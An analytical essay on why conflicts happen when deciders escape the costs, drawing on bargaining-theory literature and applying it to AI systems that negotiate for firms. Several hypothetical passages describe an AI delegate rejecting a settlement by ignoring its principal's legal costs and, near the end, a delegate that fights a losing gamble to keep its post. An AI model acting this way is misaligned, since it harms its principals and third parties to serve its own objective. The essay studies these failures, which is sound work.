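# Unpaid costs of conflict: when AI delegates fight because someone else bears the losses

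## What does the puzzle of costly war assume about who pays?

Wars, strikes and lawsuits are expensive ways to settle disputes, and the parties could in principle agree on much the same result beforehand and save the expense. Theories of why they fail to agree usually treat each side as a single actor that decides whether to fight and then bears the losses. Often, though, one person decides and others bear the losses, as when a president sends conscripts to war or a lawyer takes a client's case to trial. AI systems that negotiate for firms or states are a new example of this split, because they own nothing that they could lose.

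Suppose a supplier has delivered late and the buyer is withholding 100,000 dollars. Each firm has authorized an AI system to settle or go to court. Both systems put the supplier's chance of winning the whole sum at 60 per cent, and a trial would cost each firm 10,000 dollars. The buyer's system makes a final offer of 55,000. The supplier's system rejects it and sues, because a court would award 60,000 on average. After legal costs, the supplier can expect 50,000, which is 5,000 less than the offer. The buyer can expect to keep 30,000, compared with 45,000 under the settlement. The supplier's system chose court because it ignored the legal costs its firm would have to pay, though neither system misjudged the odds or wished the other firm harm.

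### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon asked the corresponding question about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Wars are costly but they recur, so what prevents two states from making a deal before the war that spares them the costs?

Two states, A and B, can be given the same numbers as the lawsuit. They dispute something worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 10 in the fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 50 to war, and B prefers any that leaves it more than 30, which means A gets less than 70. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70, and this is the bargaining range. In Fearon's notation, with the prize scaled to 1, the range runs from p − cA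 to p + cB, where p is A's chance of winning and cA and cB are the two sides' costs. If both sides are risk-neutral, its width is the sum of their costs, here 20. In Fearon's own example, two players divide 100 dollars and can each pay 20 for an even chance at the whole sum, so the range runs from 30 to 70.

The result shows that expecting to gain from war doesn't by itself explain why a state fights, though this is a common explanation. Suppose A holds only 30 of the 100 today, and war would leave A with an expected 50 and B with an expected 30. A would gain from war, but both would do better with a settlement that gives A 55 and B 45. A's expected gain from war therefore gives B a reason to concede something.

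Fearon lists three assumptions behind the result and thinks none of them particularly strong. Both sides know that there is some true probability that A would win, neither side likes gambling over the stakes, and the stakes can be divided, by side payments if necessary. The result depends at least as much on a further assumption, that whoever decides for A subtracts the whole of A's cost. This is easy to miss because it is built into the notation. The arithmetic doesn't require a president, a general or a piece of software to subtract that cost. If whoever decides for A subtracts nothing, A's side will refuse any offer below 60, though the people of A would gladly take 55.

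The costs in the formula are also relative to the stakes. Fearon points out that cA would be large for a state with little to gain from winning, even if it expected hardly any damage. A decider's cA can therefore be too small either because the decider escapes the damage or because they gain more from victory than the rest of the country does.

### The explanation that Fearon set aside

Fearon sorts explanations of the puzzle into three kinds. In the first, leaders are irrational, at least sometimes, and neglect the costs of war or misunderstand how their actions will lead to it. In the second, the leaders who order a war enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. He pursues only the third, in which even rational leaders who weigh all the costs and risks may end up fighting.

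He finds two mechanisms that can explain war between such rational, unified states. In the first, each side has private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, so talk alone may not reveal which deals are available. In the second, the two sides can see a good deal but cannot commit to keeping it, as when a rising state cannot promise to make no further demands once it is strong. He grants that indivisible stakes could also cause a war but finds this less compelling, because states can usually pay each other or link one issue to another.

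Fearon discusses leaders who escape the costs of war mostly in his first footnote. He notes that such leaders may be perfectly rational and believes that mechanisms of this sort are "very important empirically", but he does not explore them. He concedes that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate, if cumbersome, label for his subject. At the end of the article, he defends his approach by arguing that nobody can tell how much domestic politics contributes to war without first working out how war could happen in the ideal case of rational, unified states.

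That is a reasonable order of work, but the gap between leaders and the people they lead comes back into Fearon's argument more than once. To explain why some stakes are indivisible in practice, he points largely to domestic politics. The Franco-Prussian war grew out of a quarrel over which prince should have the Spanish throne. Two candidates could in principle have taken turns, but no government could have won support for that arrangement at home. Domestic politics also matters to threats, since one way a leader can make a threat believable is to risk punishment from a domestic audience if he backs down. As Fearon acknowledges, this presupposes a state that some people run on behalf of others.

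In *The Reasons for Wars*, a survey of the theory, Jackson and Morelli (2009) add two reasons for bargaining failure to Fearon's three. One is the omitted family of explanations, in which leaders' incentives differ from those of the populations they represent. The other arises when three or more parties bargain and every possible agreement can be upset by some coalition. Jackson and Morelli count an action as rational if it maximises the expected payoff of the person who takes it, whether or not it is best for the country, so a leader who starts a ruinous war may be acting rationally. They also hold that biased leaders can bring about a war even when everyone is fully informed and a court or a great power would enforce any deal. If they are right, neither of Fearon's two mechanisms needs to be present.

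I think this is also a commitment problem, as Jackson and Morelli suggest in a note, because the bias would disappear if citizens could write a contract that made the leader feel their losses. But the failure is between the citizens and the leader, within one of the two sides. An outside power that guaranteed every treaty between A and B would remove the commitment problem that Fearon describes, but not this one.

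Unpaid costs alone need not lead to war. Fearon observes that even if leaders bear none of a war's costs, there will still be agreements that both prefer to fighting, provided that both are averse to risk. Suppose each decider values an amount by its square root, so that a second 50 is worth less than the first. If fighting gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning 100 and B a 40 per cent chance, it is worth the same as a certain 36 to A's decider and a certain 16 to B's. Even with the costs of war set at zero, both deciders prefer any split that gives A between 36 and 84 to fighting. A leader who escapes the costs therefore has one less reason to settle, but may still settle to avoid the risk. War usually requires a further incentive to fight, such as political bias, which is a decider's share of the gains from war divided by the decider's share of what is at risk, or gambling for resurrection,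 where a leader close to removal takes a bad risk because only a lucky result can save their position.

### Principals, delegates and third parties

A delegate (a political leader, proxy force or AI system) makes decisions on behalf of a principal (a person, firm or state). Economists call the delegate an "agent", but that word now also means an AI system that acts on its own. *Delegation under anarchy*, an essay by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues on how states control international organisations, defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority and requires that a principal be able both to grant the authority and to take it back. This test excludes many people who have a stake in the outcome. A third party is anyone harmed by a conflict who is neither a principal nor a delegate in it, and third parties typically cannot dismiss the delegate whose choices hurt them.

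Agency slack is the room a delegate has to act differently from how its principal would want. Hawkins and colleagues instead call this room "autonomy" and use "slack" for the unwanted act itself. They divide slack into shirking (making too little effort) and slippage (steering the outcome towards the delegate's own preferences). The supplier's AI system could have shirked by never looking up the legal fees, or engaged in slippage by pursuing the largest award for its own sake.

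Slack, meaning unwanted acts, is hard to observe directly. In *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022) studied sixteen United Nations institutions and had to infer slack from what member states did afterwards, such as cutting a budget or setting up a committee to monitor staff. They acknowledge that states may cut budgets for other reasons and that some slack has not yet been penalized. This kind of measure would entirely miss slack in a firm that never connects its legal bills with its negotiating software.

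A cost is internalised if it counts in the decider's own objective, and uninternalised if it is real but does not count there. Internalising a cost is different from bearing it. A conscientious general may give full weight to losses he will never suffer, and an AI system could do the same if its objective included them.

A conflict is a costly contest that someone chose even though an available settlement would have left the principals jointly better off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for any outcome among parties with partly opposed interests that could have been better for one party without being worse for any other. Its classic examples are lawsuits and wars, but exhausting a shared fishery would also qualify.

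Miscoordination and malice can also cause costly fights, and both are easy to confuse with unpaid costs. Miscoordination is conflict between parties who both want a peaceful outcome but fail to settle on the same one. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated the underlying failure in a small experiment with two language models that both aimed to make way for an emergency vehicle. One was trained on American rules and moved right, while the other was trained on Indian rules and moved left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Malice, or spite, is valuing harm to the other side for its own sake. A malicious supplier might refuse 55,000 because a trial would cost the buyer another 15,000. Fearon allows for something close to this when he says that war is wasteful unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake.

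### Two ways for a cost to drop out

In the lawsuit above, the delegate ignored its own principal's costs. The supplier pays the 10,000, and its managers would have taken the 55,000 if anyone had shown them the calculation.

Suppose instead that the supplier's contracts let it pass its legal costs on to its subcontractors. A trial is then worth the full 60,000 to the supplier, so a delegate that serves it faithfully should reject 55,000, and its managers would approve if they saw the sums. The subcontractors lose 10,000 and have no authority to withdraw. To the other side, this delegate looks the same as one that ignores its own principal's costs, since both refuse anything below 60,000. Better obedience to the principal would correct only the delegate that ignores those costs, because the faithful one is already obeying when it refuses.

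*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a formal model that helps to classify the two cases. Each principal hands all its decisions to one AI delegate, and delegates and principals have separate payoffs. The paper distinguishes problems of control, where a delegate departs from its principal's preferences, from problems of cooperation, where delegates may serve their principals faithfully and still do badly together. Either kind can come from the delegates' aims or from their lack of skill. The system that ignores the supplier's own legal bill has a control problem, since it may have the wrong objective, or it may have the right one but be unable to estimate a lawyer's fees. The paper also shows that even under perfect control, principals can end up far short of what they could have had. Hammond and colleagues likewise warn that aligning AI agents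 with their own principals will not prevent conflict where the principals' interests diverge.

The subcontractors fit this model less well, because it measures welfare as an average over the principals and gives third parties no payoff. As long as the buyer still pays its own 10,000, a settlement at, say, 62,000 would leave both firms better off than a trial, so a trial would still be a conflict in the sense defined above. If outsiders paid for both sides, no settlement could improve on the trial for the two firms together. All of the waste would then fall on people whom neither delegate represents, and would not be counted in the model's measure of welfare.

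A buyer's system that understood its opponent's calculations could have offered 62,000 at the start, and either the obedient delegate or the careless one would have accepted. If such an offer is always available, ignoring unpaid costs only gets a side better terms, and a fight still requires private information, a broken promise or some other failure. Are unpaid costs then a distinct cause of conflict, and can an AI delegate have them?

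## Does a decider who escapes the costs fight despite an available deal?

A leader who ignores the costs of war demands more for peace, but there is usually still a deal that both sides would accept. In the example of two states disputing 100, A had a 60 per cent chance of winning, war cost each side 10, and the bargaining range ran from 50 to 70. If A's decider ignores A's losses, the range shrinks to between 60 and 70. If B's decider also ignores B's losses, B will concede no more than 60, so 60 is the only split both will accept. Both deciders are then indifferent between that split and war, so neither has a positive reason to fight.

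A decider can also count part of the cost. If kA and kB are the two deciders' cost weights, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully counted), the range of acceptable deals runs from 60 − 10kA to 60 + 10kB. Its width is 10 × (kA + kB), so ignoring costs can shrink the range to a single deal at 60 but cannot eliminate it. The range vanishes only if a decider also gets something from fighting that no deal provides. Suppose A's decider ignores the costs and values the prestige of leading a war as much as 15 of the disputed 100. A's side then refuses anything below 75, and B offers at most 70. Game Theory 101's *Bargaining and Leaders*, a short online lesson, treats a leader's private costs and benefits as changes to the cost of war, so that the range disappears only once the leader gains enough directly from fighting.

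### What a narrower range does

A narrow range of deals still makes it easier for other causes to start a war. Suppose B does not know how strong A is, and thinks it equally likely that A would win 60 per cent or 45 per cent of the time. B makes one final offer. If A's decider counts A's losses, a strong A accepts 50 or more and a weak A accepts 35 or more. An offer of 50 settles the dispute for certain and leaves B with 50. An offer of 35 leaves B with 65 if A is weak, but a strong A will fight, and B then expects 40 − 10 = 30. The lower offer is therefore worth 47.5 to B on average, so B offers 50.

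If A's decider now ignores A's losses, a strong A accepts no less than 60 and a weak A no less than 45. B can offer 60, which either type accepts, and keep 40. If B offers 45 instead, it gets 55 when A is weak and 30 when A is strong and fights, an average of 42.5. B therefore offers 45, and war follows half the time. B is no more uncertain than before, and its own decider still counts every loss. But because A's decider ignores A's losses, B would have to give up so much to guarantee peace that it does better on average by risking war. Jackson and Morelli's survey uses a similar pair of strong and weak countries to explain how private information leads to war, and there too war follows only if the losses from fighting are small enough.

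The same thing happens when a state cannot commit to a deal. Suppose everyone knows that A's chance of winning is 60 per cent this year and will be 75 per cent next year. If A's decider counts the 10 that war costs A, A will leave B alone next year as long as A has at least 65, so B can hope to keep as much as 35. If A's decider ignores that cost, A will attack unless it has 75, so B can keep 25 at most. Fighting this year is worth 30 to B, so a deal could hold if A's decider counts the cost, but B does better to attack at once if A's decider ignores it. In both examples A's prospects vary by 15, which is less than the 20 in total costs counted when both deciders count their own side's, but more than the 10 counted when only B's decider does.

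Losses to third parties do not affect the range, because neither decider has a reason to count them. If the same war also cost neighbouring countries 40 in lost trade and care for refugees, it would destroy 60 instead of 20, but the range would still run from 50 to 70. Counting the neighbours' 40 would widen the range, which would protect them against a war caused by B's uncertainty or A's growing strength.

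### Political bias

Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War* (2007), describe leaders whom the other side cannot buy off, even when both sides have full information and can sign a binding treaty. These leaders differ from others in their political bias, which is their share of any spoils divided by their share of the country's wealth. A leader who owns 10 per cent of the wealth but would collect 30 per cent of the spoils has a bias of 3.

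In their model, war costs each country a fraction C of its wealth whoever wins, and the winner takes a further fraction G of the loser's wealth. Suppose that A wins with probability p and that the countries' wealth is wA and wB. A's leader owns a share s of A's wealth and would receive a share s′ of the spoils. The leader's expected gain from war is s′ × p × G × wB. The leader's expected loss is s × [C + (1 − p) × G] × wA, because war costs the fraction C for certain and defeat costs a further G. Dividing both by s, and writing b for the bias s′/s, gives the condition for A's leader to want a war:

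b × p × G × wB > [C + (1 − p) × G] × wA

A leader's choices depend only on the ratio between the share of the country they own and the share of the spoils they would take. A leader who owns 1 per cent of the country and would take 3 per cent of the spoils makes the same choices as one with 10 and 30 per cent.

In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, each country has wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each of them 10 per cent of its wealth, and the winner takes 40 per cent of the loser's. Country A as a whole has an expected gain of 20 and an expected loss of 30, so it should expect to end up worse off by going to war. But A's leader, whose bias is b, wants to attack if 20b > 30, which is true for any bias above 1.5.

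B can try to pay A to stay at peace. B is as likely to win 40 as to lose 40, so on average war costs B only the 10 that the fighting destroys, and an unbiased leader of B will pay up to 10 to avoid it. Jackson and Morelli assume that A's leader would keep the same share of such a payment as of the spoils. A leader with 10 per cent of the wealth and 30 per cent of the spoils expects to gain 6 from war and lose 3, for a net gain of 3. A payment of 10 also gives this leader 3, so the most B will pay is just enough to buy peace. If the leader's share of the spoils is 40 per cent, the net gain from war is 5, and B would have to pay 12.5 to match it. B will not pay that much, so the countries fight.

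| Bias of A's leader | Share of the spoils | Leader's expected net gain from war | Payment needed for peace | Result if B pays up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −1 | none | peace |
| 1.5 | 15% | 0 | none | peace |
| 2 | 20% | 1 | 5 | B pays |
| 3 | 30% | 3 | 10 | B just pays |
| 4 | 40% | 5 | 12.5 | war |

Why can bias close the range when ignoring the costs of fighting cannot? Subtracting the payment that A's leader needs from the most that an unbiased B will pay gives the width of the range:

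C × wB + C × wA / b − (1 − p) × G × wA × (1 − 1/b)

The terms with C are the costs of fighting as the two leaders count them. They can shrink but can't fall below zero. The term with G is the part of A's possible losses in defeat that A's leader does not count, and it is subtracted from the width of the range. With a bias of 1, this term is zero and the range is 20 wide, the sum of the two countries' costs. With a bias of 4, the width is 10 + 2.5 − 15 = −2.5, so no payment is acceptable to both leaders.

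B can therefore always buy off a leader who ignores only the destruction. A strongly biased leader also discounts the land and wealth that the country would lose in defeat, because other people would bear that loss. To make peace as attractive as war to such a leader, B would have to pay more than it expects to lose by fighting, since B might win.

A treaty could in principle offer A's leader the same bet without the destruction. Both leaders, however biased, would prefer a coin toss for 40 per cent of the loser's wealth to a war. In their survey, Jackson and Morelli credit the political scientist Robert Powell with suggesting such a lottery for prizes that cannot be divided, and they note that the loser may refuse to honour the outcome. Their model of bias allows only fixed payments, and I think its conclusion depends on this more than it first appears. The coin toss would not satisfy a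 leader who gains from the fighting itself, in glory, power or a better chance of staying in office. Jackson and Morelli mean bias to cover such gains too, although they model all of them as a share of the spoils.

### When neither leader is biased

If both leaders are unbiased, some payment will always prevent war, provided that the country receiving it can commit to peace. Jackson and Morelli call this unbiased peace. It can hold even when one country wants to attack. Suppose A's wealth is only 50 and everything else stays the same. An unbiased leader of A now expects to gain 20 from war and lose 15, a net gain of 5, because a poor country has less to lose than to win. B expects a net loss of 20, so any payment between 5 and 20 suits both. The width of that range, 15, is again the total cost of the fighting, 5 for A and 10 for B.

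Jackson and Morelli offer this as a new explanation of why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming that elected leaders tend to be less biased than dictators. If they are right, two democracies with sufficiently biased leaders could still go to war. The theory is hard to check against history because, as they note, researchers have mostly studied the wars that happened, not the payments that prevented wars.

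Two moderate biases can cause a war that neither would cause alone. Suppose the countries are equally rich again and B's leader has a bias of 1.2. That isn't enough to make B attack, but this leader also looks forward to the spoils, so B will pay at most 6 for peace. If A's leader has a bias of 2.5, A needs 8 to stay at peace. An unbiased leader of B would have paid 8, but this one won't, so the countries go to war.

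Bias can also fall below 1, for example when a leader gives losses extra weight because a defeat might remove them from office. With a bias of 0.5, B's leader would pay up to 20, which is enough to satisfy any leader of A, however biased. But 20 is twice what war would cost B on average, so B's citizens would be better off fighting than paying that much.

All of these payments are for cases where A keeps its word. Without a binding treaty, B also has to worry that A will use the money to fight. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, A's leader has a bias of 4, and a payment of 10 raises A's chance of winning from one half to three quarters. A takes the money and attacks, though a payment of 8 would have kept the peace.

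### Why don't the losers pay the leader to keep the peace?

When A's leader has a bias of 4, the leader expects to gain 5 from war and the other citizens of A expect to lose 15. If the other citizens paid the leader 6 to stay at peace, everyone in A would be better off. B could also pay the leader directly, and 5 paid this way would have the same effect as 12.5 paid to the country. Jackson and Morelli discuss both kinds of payment. They accept that there would be no war if everyone involved could make payments and fully commit to their promises, so their explanation requires some imperfection in the bargaining.

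This imperfection is central to *War as a Redistributive Problem* (2021), by the political scientist Jason Davis. He argues that a group's political influence matters less for whether a country goes to war when it is easy to move value between groups. Immanuel Kant complained in 1795 that a ruler who gives up none of his pleasures may resolve on war "as on a pleasure party". Davis replies, in effect, that the people who would suffer could still make peace more attractive to the ruler. If they don't, the old question of why anyone chooses a wasteful war remains, but it is now about groups within the country.

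In his model, a government makes a final offer to a foreign state. One group at home receives the proceeds of a war, and another receives the proceeds of a settlement. The government can then tax either group to compensate the other, but some of the money may be lost in the transfer. If nothing is lost, the government always settles, even if it cares a thousand times as much about the group that would benefit from war. This is because a settlement is worth more in total, and the government can give that group a large part of it.

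Davis gives a numerical case in which this fails. The prize is worth 8 to the government's side if it wins a war and 2 if it loses, the odds are even, and war costs 1. A settlement would bring in 6. The government gives three times as much weight to the group that benefits from war. If nothing were lost in transfer, it would settle and give that group three quarters of the 6, or 4.5. But if only 30 per cent of what it takes from the beneficiaries of peace arrives, the group gets 1.35 from a settlement. War would leave the group with either 5.25 or 0.75 after the government taxed it to compensate everyone else, and the government chooses war.

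Davis is right that political bias cannot cause a war by itself, but payments would remove it only under demanding conditions. In the example with a bias of 4, citizens who would lose 15 can afford to pay the leader 5 unless more than about two thirds of the money is lost on the way. That margin disappears if many of the people who would pay for the war are absent. Suppose the government borrows to fight, so that 11 of the 15 falls on future taxpayers. Today's citizens would then lose only 4, so they would rather let the war happen than pay the leader 5. Davis describes the Iraq War in similar terms. The United States borrowed heavily to pay for it, which moved much of the cost to future taxpayers, whom presidents have little reason to consider.

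Foreign third parties are in a similar position. They may be alive and well informed, but they often have no way to pay a leader in another country. If many people would each lose a little, they also have to agree on who contributes, and each would prefer that the others pay.

Long delays and very fast decisions can also prevent a deal. Jackson and Morelli point out that when armies were weeks or months away from the rulers who sent them, the delay could prevent an agreement even if a good one existed. In the lawsuit between the supplier and the buyer, the supplier's AI system could reject a final offer before any manager had read it, and the subcontractors might never hear of it.

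Citizens who would pay their leader not to fight also often can't tell whether the leader rejected a deal for the sake of the spoils or because the other side could not be trusted. If they pay any leader who threatens war, they give leaders who never meant to fight a reason to threaten it. And once a leader has taken the money, something must still stop that leader from going to war.

Davis would accept much of this, since he expects free transfers to be the exception. He also counts political embarrassment as a cost of transfers, because a government could hardly tax potential soldiers in peacetime to compensate arms manufacturers for missing a war. In his model, a slight loss in compensating the beneficiaries of war makes no difference under full information, but when the foreign state's costs are uncertain, it can make the government bargain harder, which makes war more likely.

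Davis illustrates this with the American Revolutionary War. By the estimates he cites, about 40 per cent of the colonial population actively supported the war, although Britain's trade laws cost the colonies only about 0.6 per cent of their income. But the burden fell heavily on tobacco planters, and British duties also threatened the business of influential merchants. The colonies had few taxes or spending programmes through which everyone else could have compensated these groups. The missing payments are therefore easy to identify in this case, though Davis does not claim that it proves his theory, and the colonists had other grievances.

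Side payments can help to keep a war going. If a government can easily tax the people who gain from a war, it can use the money to buy the consent of those who suffer from it. Davis suggests reading the steep new taxes on high incomes and war profits during the First World War as part of such a bargain, which kept up support at home. These payments do nothing for third parties whose consent the government does not need.

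### Votes on conscription in the US Congress

It is hard to establish whether leaders become more willing to send others to fight when they escape the costs, because those who escape them also differ in party, ideology and the voters they answer to. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) gets around this problem by using the family records of American legislators who voted on conscription in the House and Senate between 1917 and 1974, a period that covers the two World Wars, Korea and Vietnam. Legislators with a draft-age son had something personal at risk in these votes, while those with a daughter of the same age had much less. Whether a legislator's child is a son or a daughter is nearly random.

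They identified 248 votes related to conscription and used newspaper reports from the time to work out whether a yes vote supported or opposed the draft, which was clear for 140 of them. For the main analysis, they also excluded 37 votes on changing the draft ages, which left 103. Raising the upper age limit, for example, exposes some sons to the draft but makes the army less likely to call up others.

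Legislators with at least one draft-age son supported conscription in 56 per cent of votes, while those with a draft-age daughter and no draft-age son supported it in 63 per cent. After accounting for each legislator's number of children and number of sons, McGuirk and colleagues put the difference at 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on what else they controlled for. The smallest estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

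They also compared legislators whose only son was just below the upper draft age limit with those whose only son was just above it. Support for conscription was about 19 points higher among those whose son had become too old. The same comparison for only daughters showed no such jump. When they followed the same legislators as their children moved in and out of draft age, they found an effect of 6 to 11 points, which fixed differences in ideology cannot explain.

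McGuirk and colleagues found that legislators' support for conscription rose by about 12.5 points within a year of their youngest son passing the age limit, although the estimate for that single year is again only weakly significant. The rise is hard to reconcile with the objection that having a son at risk simply teaches legislators what war does to families, and so to care about other people's sons. McGuirk and colleagues reasoned that such a lesson should last after the son is safe.

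These effects are large for a fairly small risk. By comparison, belonging to the president's party was associated with an 11-point increase in support. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man who registered for the draft had about a 0.2 per cent chance of dying in battle, though he also risked injury and lost earnings. They also calculate that if every legislator had been exposed, 30 of the 88 votes in which a majority favoured conscription would have gone the other way. One of these was a failed attempt in the Senate in 1970 to effectively end the draft.

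The effect may be larger than the main comparison suggests, because a draft-age daughter could have a husband who might be drafted, and McGuirk and colleagues had no data on sons-in-law. A more serious concern is that they dropped ambiguous votes, which required judgement. As a check, they classified votes by how well-known supporters and opponents of war had voted. This restored many of the dropped votes and produced effects of about the same size. For draft-related votes outside the main sample, the estimates were in the same direction, but they were statistically significant only when the comparison followed the same legislators over time, not when it was between different legislators. On votes unrelated to the draft, legislators with exposed sons voted like everyone else.

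McGuirk and colleagues conclude that political elites who do not internalise the costs of conflict are more likely to support it. That goes a little further than their evidence. Most of the votes they studied were about how to raise an army, often for a war that had already begun, and no foreign government was making offers that Congress could accept or refuse. The study is good evidence that deciders respond to their own share of the costs, the assumption behind theories of unpaid costs. It does not measure how often that response has made a country turn down a settlement.

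It also doesn't show which legislators weighed the costs properly. A father with a son at risk might weigh the costs of conscription more heavily than the average citizen. In the First World War, when the draft was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election. By the Cold War, the draft had become unpopular and this penalty had disappeared. Some legislators who lost their seats may have understood the costs of war better than their voters, but may also have put their own families first.

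## Why would a decider facing removal prefer a bad gamble to a settlement?

A moderate settlement is no use to a leader who will lose office over it. Suppose two sides dispute 100, and a delegate for one of them keeps its post only if its principal ends up with at least 50. The other side offers 40. If the delegate fights instead, its principal has a 30 per cent chance of ending up with 60 and otherwise gets 10, for an average of 25 after war costs of 10 are deducted. The delegate would certainly lose its post by settling but has a 30 per cent chance of keeping it by fighting, so it fights, which leaves its principal 15 worse off on average than the settlement would have.

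The opponent could prevent the war by conceding 50, but it expects to do better by fighting. Before costs, the principal would win 70 or 20, which leaves the opponent with 30 or 80, or 65 on average. After its own costs of 10, the opponent expects 55. That is less than the 60 it would keep by conceding 40, which is why it offered 40, but more than the 50 it would keep by conceding 50. Both principals prefer any settlement between 25 and 45 to war, but the delegate would lose its post under any of them.

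This is gambling for resurrection. A delegate facing removal cares about a cost only if it changes its chance of keeping the post. If war cost the principal 20 instead of 10, victory would still leave 50, enough for the delegate to keep its post, so it would fight as before even though the principal could expect only 15. At a cost of 21, the delegate would lose its post even if it won, so it would have no more reason to fight than to settle. An AI delegate whose objective has a pass mark would face the same incentive.

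Economists use the same phrase for failing banks, where the cause is limited liability: the decider's losses are capped, and any further losses fall on others. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and has assets worth 95. If it closes today, the owners get nothing and the depositors, or whoever insures them, lose 5. The owners could instead put all the assets into a venture that returns 120 with probability 0.2 and 70 otherwise. The venture is worth only 80 on average, but the owners would keep 20 if it succeeded and lose nothing more if it failed. They gain 4 on average, while the expected loss to the depositors or their insurer rises from 5 to 24. A leader who is about to lose office has likewise reached the point where further losses fall on others.

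### Why voters judge by results

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, explain why voters would adopt a rule for keeping or removing leaders that can make those leaders fight on at the country's expense. A head of state usually knows far more than the public about a possible foreign intervention. Voters can't tell whether going to war was a sensible decision at the time, so they decide whether to keep the executive based on how the war turned out.

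Suppose voters remove any executive who loses a war. An executive whose job is safe in peacetime will not start a war with a 20 per cent chance of success, because it would end in removal four times out of five. The rule deters rash wars, but once a war is going badly, stopping counts as losing. An executive who sees a 5 per cent chance of recovery can keep that chance only by fighting on, however much another year of war harms the country. Downs and Rocke call this effect paradoxical, because the mechanism that deters adventurous executives also leads them to continue wars that a well-informed public would end.

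If voters forgave executives who end losing wars, a reckless executive could take the 20 per cent chance, stop if things went wrong and stay in office. Voters lack the information to distinguish that executive from one who fought for good reasons and was unlucky. Under the strict rule, however, an executive who starts a justified war with an 80 per cent chance of success still loses office one time in five. Downs and Rocke treat this as harmful to both the executive and the voters, who dismiss someone they would have done better to keep.

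The argument is better at explaining why wars continue than why they start. It also suggests that better information would help, since voters who knew what the executive knew could reward a sensible retreat.

### A gamble with nothing hidden

Better information would not help in the model of Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, because everyone in it already knows everything relevant. Each leader needs the support of more than half of a "selectorate", the group of people whose backing keeps a leader in office. Each member supports the leader with a probability s, which rises as the outcome of the dispute improves. The leaders care only about staying in office. For a selectorate of n people, Goemans and Fey approximate a leader's chance of doing so as

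Φ[√n × (s − 1/2)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. Suppose there are 200 members and each one's probability of support equals the leader's share of the prize, so that a share of 40 out of 100 means s = 0.4. The formula then gives these chances:

| Leader's share of the disputed 100 | Chance of keeping office |
|---|---|
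| 30 | 0.2% |
| 40 | 8% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 60 | 92% |
| 70 | 99.8% |

A leader who moves from 30 to 40 raises the chance of staying in office by about 8 percentage points, and one who moves from 40 to 50 raises it by 42. The chances follow an S-shaped curve. Each improvement is worth more than the one before until the leader reaches 50, and less after that, so the leader likes risk below 50 and avoids it above. A larger selectorate makes the curve steeper and brings it closer to the strict pass mark of 50 in the first example.

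Leaders in this model can also choose how much risk to take. A general can strip one stretch of the front of troops and mass them on another, which makes a breakthrough more likely for both armies. Goemans and Fey let a leader choose any gamble whose average equals the outcome everyone already expects. To find the best one, they stretch a line tightly over the top of the S-shaped curve. For a leader with poor prospects, the line runs straight from total defeat to a point on the upper bend, so the best gamble is a bet between those two outcomes.

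For a leader who expects 40, the upper point is about 61. The gamble must still average 40, so it yields 61 about 65 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. It raises the leader's chance of staying in office from 8 per cent to about 62 per cent.

A guaranteed share of about 52 would give this leader the same 62 per cent chance of staying in office as the gamble. To prevent the gamble, the opponent must therefore concede about 12 more than the 40 that both sides expect. That would leave the opposing leader with 48 and a 38 per cent chance of staying in office. The opposing leader has the same 38 per cent chance if the gamble goes ahead, because he or she will almost certainly lose office if it succeeds and keep it if it fails.

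These two chances are equal because both selectorates care equally about the dispute. Goemans and Fey prove that, with a large enough selectorate, any difference in how much the two sides care determines whether the gamble goes ahead. It does if the endangered leader's selectorate cares more than the opponent's. If it cares less, the opponent makes concessions instead.

War is likely when no settlement would let both leaders survive. If the endangered leader needs 67 out of 100 for an even chance of survival and the opponent needs 50, no division gives both leaders that chance. If the endangered leader needs only 40, a split of 45 to 55 gives each leader at least a three-in-four chance.

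That result applies when the safer leader makes the offer. Only one leader can make offers in Goemans and Fey's game. When that leader is the one in danger, the outcome is a gamble even if some settlement would have saved both. The endangered leader gives up the chance to gamble by making an offer, so the safer leader can refuse and lose nothing. Goemans and Fey expect their main findings to hold if both leaders could make offers, but the gamble in this case seems to come from the order of moves, because the safer leader would have offered a deal if allowed to.

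Goemans and Fey also assume that war is costless. The gamble has the same average as the expected outcome, so the two countries together lose nothing by it. They argue that adding costs would not change the result, since the endangered leader strictly prefers the gamble. This is plausible, because a leader whose chance of survival rises from 8 to 62 per cent would accept a considerable loss to the country. As with political bias, a lottery could in principle replace the fighting. In the first example, drawing lots between 70 and 20 would give the delegate the same 30 per cent chance and save each side 10.

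Voters would be better off if they could commit to keeping a leader who accepts 40, as Goemans and Fey acknowledge, but nothing holds them to that promise once a bad outcome has arrived. Much of the argument depends on this assumption. Downs and Rocke explain why voters judge by results, whereas Goemans and Fey assume that support falls when the outcome is poor. If fully informed voters could see that 40 was the best available deal, some might well support the leader who got it.

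### Fearon's compulsive gambler

Fearon's bargaining range depends on leaders who do not like risk. He thinks exceptions are rare and names Hitler as a possible one. He compares a leader who likes risk to a compulsive gambler who accepts a run of bets that can be expected to destroy the state and the regime.

Goemans and Fey reply that he means someone who likes risk whatever the stakes and prospects, whereas their leaders like it only when they expect to lose office. In the table above, a leader with a share of 60 already has a 92 per cent chance of survival and would refuse the kind of gamble that a leader with 40 would take. They choose differently because of their positions, so replacing a reckless leader with a cautious one would change nothing if the cautious one had the same prospects and cared as much about staying in office. A leader who expects to lose office also lacks the aversion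 to risk that can keep the peace when leaders don't bear the costs.

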